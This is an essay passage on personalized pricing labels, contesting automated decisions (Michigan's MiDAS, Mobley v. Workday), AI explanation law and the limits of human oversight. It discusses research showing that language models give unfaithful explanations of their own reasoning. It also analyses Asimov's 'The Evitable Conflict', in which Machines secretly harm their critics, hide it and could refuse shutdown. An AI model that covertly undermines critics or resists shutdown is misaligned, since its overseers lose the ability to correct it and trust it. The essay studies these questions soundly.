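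In practice, someone has to compare prices to notice differences. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation in which hundreds of volunteers looked up the same groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. Some prices differed by as much as 23%. The following month, the attorney general wrote to Instacart about such reports and suggested that its disclosures might not be conspicuous enough, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*. Instacart said that its price tests did not use personal data. If so, the law would not have required a label on those prices, even when they differed between shoppers.

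### Will people keep reading it?

Nobody has yet shown whether New Yorkers read the price label or how long they will keep reading it. The best evidence comes from other notices, and some of it is discouraging. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join an invented social network. Most skipped its privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw the same warning and kept falling after that.

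Cookie notices are probably the closest comparison, since they also concern personal data and appear while people are trying to do something else. Christine Utz and colleagues (2019) varied the notices shown to more than 80,000 visitors to a German shopping website. People were more likely to respond when the notice was at the lower left of the screen, and more willing to accept tracking when given a simple yes-or-no choice than when asked to approve each kind of cookie. The effect of position suggests that many visitors were not weighing up their privacy when they responded.

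But people do heed some notices. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users went ahead after about a quarter of Chrome's warnings that a site might contain malware or be a scam, and after about a tenth of Firefox's. They went ahead after 70% of Chrome's warnings about a problem with a site's security certificate, which is often harmless. People seem to pay attention to warnings that interrupt them, are usually right and offer an obvious way to avoid the danger.

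The New York label has few of these advantages. It does not interrupt shoppers, and those who see it may have no better offer to turn to. Cautious retailers might also put it on every price to avoid a fine, much as many Californian businesses have overused the state's cancer warnings, and then shoppers could no longer use it to distinguish one price from another.

The best argument for the label is that it may change what companies do, even if few customers read it. A Cochrane review in 2025 found that calorie labels led people to choose meals with only about 2% fewer calories. Yet Siyi Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined studies of food labeling and found that manufacturers cut artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%. That estimate comes from only a few studies, and health campaigns and the threat of bans probably contributed to the reduction. Still, a company may change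 a product because it does not want to print what is in it. If retailers find New York's sentence as ominous as their complaint suggests, some may stop personalizing prices to avoid displaying it, which would also benefit customers who never read labels. But stores might also drop discounts that customers would have liked.

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy under which sellers should often disclose that a price is personalized, on what basis, and what types of data they used. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) describes the draft and a response from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit group, which noted that space for such details is limited. The group also suggested that the FTC judge whether a personalized price is high by comparing it with the retailer's real baseline price. Showing that baseline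 on the label would take less space than describing the data, and would be more useful to shoppers. Someone who sees "your price $4.20, standard price $3.90" knows the algorithm added 30 cents. Regulators would have to check that stores did not inflate their standard prices to make every personalized price look like a discount, as some sales advertising has long done.

Some lawmakers now want to ban the practice instead of labeling it. The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 on November 12, 2026, to prohibit most pricing based on personal data, with exceptions such as loyalty programs and student discounts. The state legislature had passed a similar bill in June, but Hochul had not acted on it by mid-November, according to Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. A ban has a great advantage over labels because it also protects people who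 would not notice them.

The ban may be harder to defend in court, however. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked part of a law against landlords' use of rent-setting software, on the ground that the software's recommendations are commercial speech. The judge called the decision a "close call". Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, expects laws that restrict pricing recommendations to be the most vulnerable to this reasoning. New York could be left with only the label, which would survive because it requires so little of sellers, even though the ban would have done more for shoppers.

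The city's bill would also require businesses that offer personalized discounts to tell shoppers, on request, what personal data the business considered in setting a price and how it considered that data. Shoppers would still have to suspect something before thinking to ask. The bill was awaiting the mayor's signature in mid-November and would take effect a year after becoming law.

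## Contesting a decision made by an unseen system

A price label leaves the price as it is, but someone who has lost a job, a loan or an unemployment check usually needs the decision itself to change. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed, and it takes five steps:

1. The person learns that there has been a decision about them.
2. They learn that a system made or shaped it.
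3. They get the reasons.
4. They find someone with the power to change it.
5. They can bear the cost of trying, in money, time and worry.

A person who gets stuck at any step benefits little from the others. An excellent appeals office does not help people who never hear of a decision, such as the critics whom the Machines quietly harm in "The Evitable Conflict", and a full explanation does not help if nobody is allowed to act on it. Small losses also accumulate across the steps, so if four out of five people got past each one, only about a third would get past all five.

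The second step matters even though people can appeal a refusal without knowing about the computer, because the fault may lie in a formula that an agency has applied to thousands of other people.

### Michigan's fraud computer

In October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide whether unemployment claimants had committed fraud. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the results and that it had automatically charged people large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

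The software compared the earnings claimants reported with those their employers reported. Employers often gave only a total for the quarter, which the software spread evenly over the weeks. Someone who earned $6,000 in January and February, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would therefore appear to have earned about $460 a week in March too. The software treated the mismatch as a sign of fraud and sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the agency recorded a finding of fraud, demanded the benefits back and could add a penalty of four times the amount.

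By August 2015 MiDAS had produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found a 93% error rate, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says this rate was for findings no human had reviewed. The agency finished a fuller review later in 2017 and found a rate of 85%. The state has acknowledged that the system accused about 40,000 people, according to the AI Incident Database.

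Many people whom MiDAS accused of fraud did not learn of the accusation in time to contest it. Michigan's unemployment agency posted its questionnaires to the online accounts that people had opened to claim benefits, and those who had found work had often stopped checking them. MiDAS also went back over six years of old claims, some from 2007. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took part of their wages or their tax refund. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give people adequate notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time.

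People who did see a questionnaire had little reason to suspect that no official had read their file, and the questionnaire did not include the reason the agency suspected them. That reason was simple, and any bookkeeper could have spotted the mistake in the averaging, but the agency did not show people the calculation. MiDAS was not opaque in the way a neural network can be.

Those who got as far as an appeal usually won; according to Open Minds, only 8% of appeals upheld the finding of fraud. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which could make the system look worse than it was, but the state's own review found nearly the same error rate. So someone at the fourth step could correct a case, but each successful appeal corrected only that case, and the agency kept running the software. The agency also had a financial reason not to examine the software too closely, since its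 penalty and interest fund grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year.

Changing the system itself took organizations with lawyers. The United Auto Workers union, the Sugar Law Center and several of the accused sued the state. In an early 2017 settlement, the state agreed to safeguards so that people would hear of accusations and have time to respond. It also had to review every fraud case the computer had generated, as Bridge Michigan reported.

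A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and sought damages for people whose pay, tax refunds and other assets the state had seized without due process. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could receive money for what they had gone through, according to Michigan Public (2022), and the state settled that October for $20 million. A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. About 3,000 people shared in it, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

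That is fewer than one in ten of the people accused. Others could get refunds through the agency's review, but not damages. The settlement covered only people whose assets the state first seized on or after March 9, 2015, because state law required notice of a claim within six months. Someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 and spent a year working out why could not join the settlement.

### Mobley v. Workday

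Michigan's claimants could eventually point to a fraud finding against them, but a rejected job applicant gets only a short email or no reply, and employers turn down most applicants for ordinary reasons. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

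Mobley had no document showing that software had screened him, so he inferred it, partly from timing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Judge Rita Lin accepted this as a plausible sign of automation and let part of the case proceed. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* quotes her as relying on "the sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions".

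The inference is reasonable, but it cannot show what kind of software was at work. An employer can set a fixed rule, such as requiring a nursing license, and a simple program can apply it at one in the morning. Lin later ruled that Workday would not be liable in that situation, because its software would be no different from a spreadsheet the employer used. Mobley's claim concerns features that make their own assessments. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

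In May 2025, Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told her that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. It also acknowledged that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, if a customer consented, could look up an applicant's score. Many applicants could have used these records to get past the second step, but they did not have them. The court had to arrange for people to be told that the software might have screened them, and they had until March 7, 2026, to join.

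On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up this group of more than 15,000 people, arguing that for the overwhelming majority "there is no evidence" that its AI had scored them. It also opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings and gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

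Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. If applicants fared equally badly with both groups, their rejections alone can't show that the features harmed them. But the comparison also illustrates the applicants' difficulty, because they cannot tell from the outside which employers screened them with AI. To test for harm, someone would need to compare scores by age, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. In 2025 Lin suggested estimating them from graduation years.

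The law is also unsettled. Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over a practice merely because it has worse effects on older people, and HR Dive reports that Workday cited two federal appeals courts that agree. Lin allowed the claim, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A month earlier, she had allowed claims under California law to proceed, even for many people who neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that the plaintiffs alleged Workday designed and ran the screening system from its California headquarters.

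This process takes time and requires lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Mobley's attorneys were disputing the judge's accusation that they had caused unreasonable delays, and were talking with the AARP Foundation and others about joining the case. By the March hearing, Mobley will have been suing for four years, and the second step will still be in dispute for most of the people who joined him.

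### The little person in the machine

News reports about MiDAS often say that a computer accused people of fraud. Yale law professor Jack Balkin warned against taking such language literally in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data* (2017). He calls the mistake the homunculus fallacy, in which people imagine a tiny human inside the machine and credit it with good or bad motives. Asimov's robot stories encourage this fallacy, since Calvin interviews robots much as a psychologist interviews patients.

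Balkin concludes that the laws of robotics we need should govern people and organizations. Governments and businesses use the machines to exercise power over others, so anyone with a complaint about a program has a dispute with whoever runs it. He proposes that operators owe good faith to their own customers and users, and that businesses also have duties to the wider public. He considers the harm from algorithms more like pollution, in which a factory makes its neighbors bear part of its costs, than like deliberate discrimination. MiDAS fits this comparison well, because the Michigan agency saved on staff and claimants bore the consequences of its mistakes, without anyone needing to wish them harm.

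Lin's 2024 order follows similar reasoning. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those based on the software's effects, which do not depend on anyone's intentions. She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who did not know what the tool did would not intend to discriminate. If the law did not cover the vendor either, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin held that a vendor can count as an employer's agent when the employer has handed it a job such as rejecting applicants, whether it uses people or software to do it.

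Balkin advises claimants to look for the people behind the machine but doesn't say which of them to sue. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters and hiring managers decided. A recruiter might say that he interviewed only the applicants the software marked as strong. Both could be telling the truth. A claimant who follows Balkin's advice may therefore find several parties, each responsible for too little to be worth suing alone.

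### Reasons told as a story

In "Runaround", Powell works out why Speedy is running in circles, and his explanation sounds much like a person describing a dilemma. Reed, Grieman and Early (2021), in *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, call this an "Asimov explanation", an account of a machine's decision as a line of thought. They argue that such stories have taught people, including lawmakers, to expect these explanations from any intelligent machine, and that many real systems can't provide them.

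A neural network learns patterns from examples and estimates which answer is most likely. Its answer has no chain of motives behind it, and an engineer who turned its workings into rules might get something like "if this pixel is brighter than that value, then...", repeated many times. Even a system built from rules can have millions of paths through them. Engineers can still report how often the system is right overall, though an individual learns nothing about their own case from this. They can often identify the inputs that mattered most, and they can change one input at a time to see whether the result changes.

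Reed and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. Its records show that it first classified the pedestrian as a plastic bag, with a probability of 0.82, because the data on outline arrived before the data on shape. When the shape data arrived, it reclassified him as a person, with a probability of 0.91, and braked too late. A human driver might say that he mistook the man's flapping coat for a bag and braked as soon as he realized. The driver's account is a better story, but it rests on memory, which people tend to revise in their own favor. A civil court would also judge his account by probability, accepting it if it was more likely than not to be true.

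The paper therefore argues that engineers should develop explanations that courts and regulators can use, and that the law should accept explanations that give probabilities and that later evidence may correct. This makes sense for investigating a crash or deciding whether to allow a product onto the road. Requiring a complete explanation could effectively ban useful systems that are safer than people.

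The paper is less convincing when it says Asimov and other storytellers are "clearly" to blame for the demand for stories. People expected officials to give reasons long before there were robots, because a person who knows the reasons can find mistakes in them. A probability is least useful for this purpose. A claimant told that she is 91% likely to have committed fraud has nothing to dispute, but if she learns that the agency has her earning $460 a week in March, she can produce her last pay slip.

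For individuals, the most useful of these explanations is probably the counterfactual explanation, which engineers get by changing the inputs. An applicant who is told "The bank would have approved the loan if your record had not shown a missed payment in May" knows what to check, and what to do differently next time if the record is right, even though the explanation does not describe the inside of the model.

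### When the machine explains itself

Reed and colleagues wrote their paper a year before ChatGPT came out. Anyone can now ask a language model why it ranked one applicant below another and get a clear paragraph of reasons within seconds. Such answers have the form of Asimov explanations, so the shortage they described seems to be over.

A model's explanation of its decision is also generated text, and it may not describe how the model reached that decision. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the steps inside one of the company's models as it added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the rough size of the total, and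 another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

People also make up reasons for their actions, and often believe them. But a lawyer can question a recruiter under oath and compare the answer with how he treated other applicants. Asking a model again may only produce another fluent paragraph. A false explanation can also be worse than none, because an applicant who believes she was rejected for a gap in her work history will spend her effort explaining the gap.

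So a model's explanation of its own decision is best treated as a guess to test. If the gap is the stated reason, someone can remove it from the application, change nothing else and run the model again, preferably many times. If the ranking stays the same, the explanation was wrong. An applicant can't do this because she has no access to the employer's system, but the employer, the vendor or a regulator could.

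### What the law offers

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorizes. In the first two cases, the organization must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their view and contest the decision. Other articles entitle people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

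The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. The German company SCHUFA calculates credit scores, and banks decide whether to lend. When a woman whom a bank had turned down asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it cited trade secrecy and gave her only an outline. SCHUFA could say that it had not refused anybody a loan, and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Lin reached a similar result seven months later by a different legal route. In Europe, a "low" skills match might count as an automated decision even if a recruiter issued the rejection, but the applicant would still need to show how much the recruiter had relied on the match.

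In its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court explained what people can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable account of how the check had actually used their data to reach the result. Handing over a formula would not be enough, but describing how different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation, might be. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

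Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the organization that made a decision using a "high-risk" system. These include many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part. It was due to apply in August 2026, but Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies agreed in May to delay the Act. They moved the rules that define and govern these high-risk uses to December 2027. Article 86 depends on that definition, so it would be unwise to rely on it before then.

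Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, SB 26-189, starts on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and essential government services. Its provisions include notice before use, a plain-language explanation, a right to correct data, human review and a duty to keep records for three years, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

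| | GDPR Article 22 and related rights | AI Act Article 86 | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in early December 2026? | Yes | Not in practice | No |
| Learning about the system | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | No, though another article requires notice | Yes, before use |
| Getting reasons | Yes, including how the data led to the result | Yes, the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, in plain language |
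| Finding someone who can change the decision | Often, but weaker where a law authorizes the decision | No | Yes, through human review |

The exception for decisions that a law authorizes could matter a lot in a case like Michigan's. A European country could pass a law allowing its benefits agency to automate fraud findings. The law would have to include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not explicitly require these to include a right to a human reviewer, although it does for contracts.

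None of these laws does much to reduce the cost of contesting a decision. A complaint to a European data protection authority is free, but following it through may not be. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian court ruled that the company owed the customer an explanation. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, and the dispute over a phone contract worth €120 a year went to the EU's highest court. Few people would persist that long, though the customer's case now benefits everyone who asks for an explanation.

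Rights that individuals must exercise one at a time are also poorly suited to finding discrimination. An applicant aged 55 who learns that her skills match was "low" cannot see whether the software gives that grade to older people more often. Colorado's 2024 law addressed this by requiring companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law drops both that duty and the impact assessments that might have revealed a problem, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government that the old law demanded too much. Companies will have less paperwork, but rejected applicants will have to do more to detect discrimination themselves. The requirement to keep records for three years may be the new law's most useful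 provision, if a regulator or court uses them to compare the scores of thousands of people.

Colorado, the GDPR and Michigan's 2017 settlement all rely on a human reviewer to correct mistakes. Michigan also has some evidence on how well that works. When the agency reviewed fraud cases from the MiDAS years in which its staff had taken part in the original decision, it found that 44% of them were wrong too.

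## When people are in charge only in name

Michigan's staff could have caught many of their mistakes by looking at claimants' pay slips. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, Asimov imagined capable, diligent officials who are formally in command but cannot correct the computers that advise them.

### Small errors in a perfect economy

By 2052 the world has four regions, and each has a Machine that works out how its economy should run. People still hold the offices, with a Vice Co-ordinator heading each region and Stephen Byerley, the politician from "Evidence", above them as World Co-ordinator. Under the Machines' guidance, war, unemployment and overproduction have disappeared.

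Then small problems appear. LitCharts' *I, Robot* lists a canal in Mexico that is two months behind schedule, a shortfall at the mercury mines in Almaden, and layoffs at a hydroponics plant. These matter because the Machines are not supposed to make mistakes. Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* explains that Byerley cannot rely on human engineers alone to find the fault, because earlier computers helped to build the present ones. When he asks the Machines what is happening, they reply, "The matter admits of no explanation."

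Byerley tours the regions and interviews the four Vice Co-ordinators. One of them sees his post as mainly administrative, according to COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*. Byerley also finds that several people and companies involved in the errors have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He suspects its members of ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and proposes suppressing the movement.

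Susan Calvin tells him he has it backward. Executives who disobey a Machine can't upset its calculations for long, because their disobedience becomes data for the next calculation. If a manager always produces 5% less than the Machine recommends, the Machine can allow for the shortfall. Calvin therefore infers that the Machines are making the errors deliberately. Each error makes an opponent of the Machines lose a job or some influence, and does little other damage.

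### From "a human" to "humanity"

The First Law forbids a robot to harm a human, but a Machine that plans an economy can hardly follow it literally. Some people lose their jobs if the Machine moves steel production to another city, and others may never get jobs if it doesn't. Calvin concludes that the Machines apply the Law to humanity as a whole, an idea Asimov later developed into the Zeroth Law.

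The rest follows from the further belief that humanity would suffer badly without the Machines. Anyone who might get rid of them is then a danger to humanity, and the First Law does not let a Machine stand by while humanity is in danger. It must weaken its opponents while hurting them as little as possible. It must also keep this secret, because people would be unhappy to find out and might resist.

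This reasoning puts the Machines' self-protection above obedience. Speedy, the robot on Mercury, has to protect himself only under the Third Law, which ranks below obedience. The Machines protect themselves under the First Law because they believe that humanity needs them. If Byerley ordered them to shut down, they could apparently refuse without breaking any Law. Nobody gave them this power. They acquired it by concluding, perhaps correctly, that they were indispensable.

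### Do the Machines really decide?

The story contains an argument about how people can lose control without losing their jobs:

1. The Machines give better advice than people do.
2. Nobody can check the advice.
3. Ignoring it is costly.
4. Officials therefore follow it, so they keep their offices while the Machines decide.

Peace and full employment are good evidence that the Machines' advice is better overall, but not that every piece of advice is good for the person who receives it. If Calvin is right, some of it is bad on purpose. An executive in the Society would have done better to ignore the Machine when it was working to remove him, but he had no way to know when that was, and the Machine's excellent record gave him a reason to trust it.

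People can partly check the advice. Nobody can follow the calculations, but people can count tons of mercury and see that a canal is late, which is how Byerley knows that something is wrong. But he doesn't know what would have happened under a different plan, so he can't tell whether the cause is a mistake, bad luck or a deliberate sacrifice.

Ignoring the Machine's advice is risky, partly because of how people assign blame. A manager who overrides the Machine and loses money has to explain himself, while one who follows it and loses the same amount can say he did what anyone would have done. Managers may therefore follow advice they privately doubt. A company that plans without the Machine also has to compete with companies that plan with it. All the companies in a region could give up the Machine together, but they would probably be poorer.

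The conclusion holds fairly well for everyday decisions about production. It is weaker for large political choices, because Byerley still has the authority to ban a movement or to try to switch the Machines off. But he has misunderstood the problem, so he is about to use that authority against the Machines' critics. An official with real power can still serve a machine's purposes if he does not know what it is doing.

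### Calvin's guess

Asimov gives no independent proof that Calvin is right. She has no confession from the Machines, no record of their reasoning and no test. Her main evidence is that the errors hurt members of the Society, but Byerley's theory predicts the same thing, because members who ignore good advice will suffer when their projects go wrong.

Calvin chooses between the theories by reasoning that the Machines are too capable to let disobedience upset their plans. This is plausible in a world where they have ended war, but it assumes the Machines are competent, which the errors have put in doubt. She also takes their refusal to explain as a sign that they are protecting people from the truth. A Machine that had no idea what was wrong might give a similar answer, and Calvin accepts that people can only guess.

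Her theory is also hard to disprove, because it can explain an end to the errors (the Machines have finished removing their opponents) as easily as more errors (they have more opponents to remove). But Byerley could test one of its predictions by looking for members of the Society who had followed the Machines' instructions exactly. If their projects failed more often than those of obedient nonmembers in similar jobs, disobedience could not explain the difference. Nobody in the story suggests this test, though it would take only membership lists, production records and the original instructions.

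### What an overseer needs

Human oversight means that people watch an AI system and can correct or stop it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to work out when oversight is effective. They assume its main purpose is to reduce risk and argue that an overseer needs to meet four conditions. Byerley's office does poorly on two of them.

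| Condition | What the overseer must have | Byerley's office |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | A way to change what the system does, or its effects | Weak: he can give orders, but the Machines adjust to disobedience |
| Knowledge of the situation | Enough understanding to spot a risk and know what would reduce it | Poor: he sees results but gets no reasons |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Good: he is alert, free to act and willing to investigate |
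| Fitting intentions | A wish to do the job properly | Fairly good: he cares about human control, but first suspects the critics |

Sterz and colleagues distinguish "pseudo-options" for intervening, such as a stop button that doesn't work, from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. If Calvin is right, telling a factory to depart from its plan is a pseudo-option, because the Machine will compensate for the change. Switching the Machines off might be a real option, but Byerley would be risking the return of war and hunger because of a delayed canal.

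His intentions are good, but his position may bias him. The world he governs depends on the Machines, so he finds it easier to suspect their enemies than the Machines themselves. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in a manager who must both pick the best candidates with hiring software and guard against the software's unfairness. If the only remedy is to interview people the software ranked lower, the manager has a reason not to look for unfairness.

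According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. An official who lacks power or knowledge would then be the wrong person to blame, whatever their job title. In an experiment on overseeing a drone, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between themselves and a crash. An organization may still find such a person useful, because it can tell the public that a human was in charge.

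### What happens with real overseers

To examine how governments use this assurance, the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that most of the evidence contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.

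An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve each one. Giving the clerk real discretion may not help, because people wrongly accept some of an algorithm's recommendations and wrongly reject others. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. But American judges often reject algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and several studies found that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's output increased people's trust in recommendations that were wrong.

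Green traces part of the problem to a mismatch that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An organization buys a system because it performs better than the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its errors. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making a prediction oneself. This isn't true of every task, since checking that a suggested route avoids a closed road is easier than planning the route. But a judge who sees a score for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime has no comparable fact to check it against.

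In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. The court wanted the benefits of the algorithm without admitting that it had influenced anyone, but Green points out that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences.

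Green also objects that oversight policies make bad systems look safe and shift blame to the people operating them. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The investigators had been careless, but they had not chosen to give the police a system that the chief acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

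Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Green mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. Those four all tested experts on tasks that resembled their work, while five of the nine that found the bias used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. People who are paid by the task have a reason to hurry, so these five studies may exaggerate how readily a professional would defer to a machine.

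### Pathologists and cadets

AI advice can influence experts too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples. They gave their own estimate first, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise theirs. The researchers counted how often the advice moved an expert's estimate across a 25% threshold.

In 560 assessments with AI support, experts switched their judgment to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 of these cases the switch corrected a mistake, and in the other 38 it replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The researchers counted those 38 cases as automation bias, a rate of about 7% of all assessments. Because the AI was right in some of the 560, the rate was higher among assessments where its advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make experts give in more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The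 sample was too small for the planned statistical tests, so these figures are only descriptive.

On these threshold decisions, the advice did slightly more harm than good. A more accurate AI could easily have reversed this, so the error rate of either the AI or the expert alone doesn't show how well they will work together.

*What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with US Army cadets at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. The cadets' training may have helped them resist bad advice, although they also differ from the public in other ways. It did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice. An employer that only teaches its staff to distrust the computer could therefore replace one kind of error with another.

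Even a little extra effort can discourage people from overriding a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took more work. An office might require staff to fill in a form whenever they disagree with the system. The form creates a useful record, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people who doubt they can justify an override may not attempt one.

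### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in order to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of trouble;
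- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027, as the starting date for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028, for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The delay is partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that are supposed to spell out what the law requires. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

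The article covers power and knowledge fairly well, but awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. The warnings about biased writing assistants did not work either. Sterz and colleagues also note that the article mentions a system's output but not its input, though an overseer may need to understand both. In Michigan, the crucial clue, the averaged earnings, was in the input.

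A stop button would not help Byerley much. Article 14 requires a system that can halt "in a safe state", and the world economy has no such state once nobody remembers how to run it without the Machines. A safe stop requires a fallback, such as trained staff, an older program or a paper procedure, and an organization has to pay for it while the system is working well.

### The computer that got the credit

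Asimov reversed the situation in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961). Earth has just defeated the Denebians, and everyone credits Multivac, the giant computer that directed the war. Three leaders meet to celebrate and begin to confess.

John Henderson, the chief programmer, admits that he altered the data before giving them to Multivac because he could not trust the incoming reports. Max Jablonski lacked the staff and spare parts to keep the computer in good repair, so he altered its results. Lamar Swift, the head of the government, did not trust the reports he received and made the final decisions by tossing a coin.

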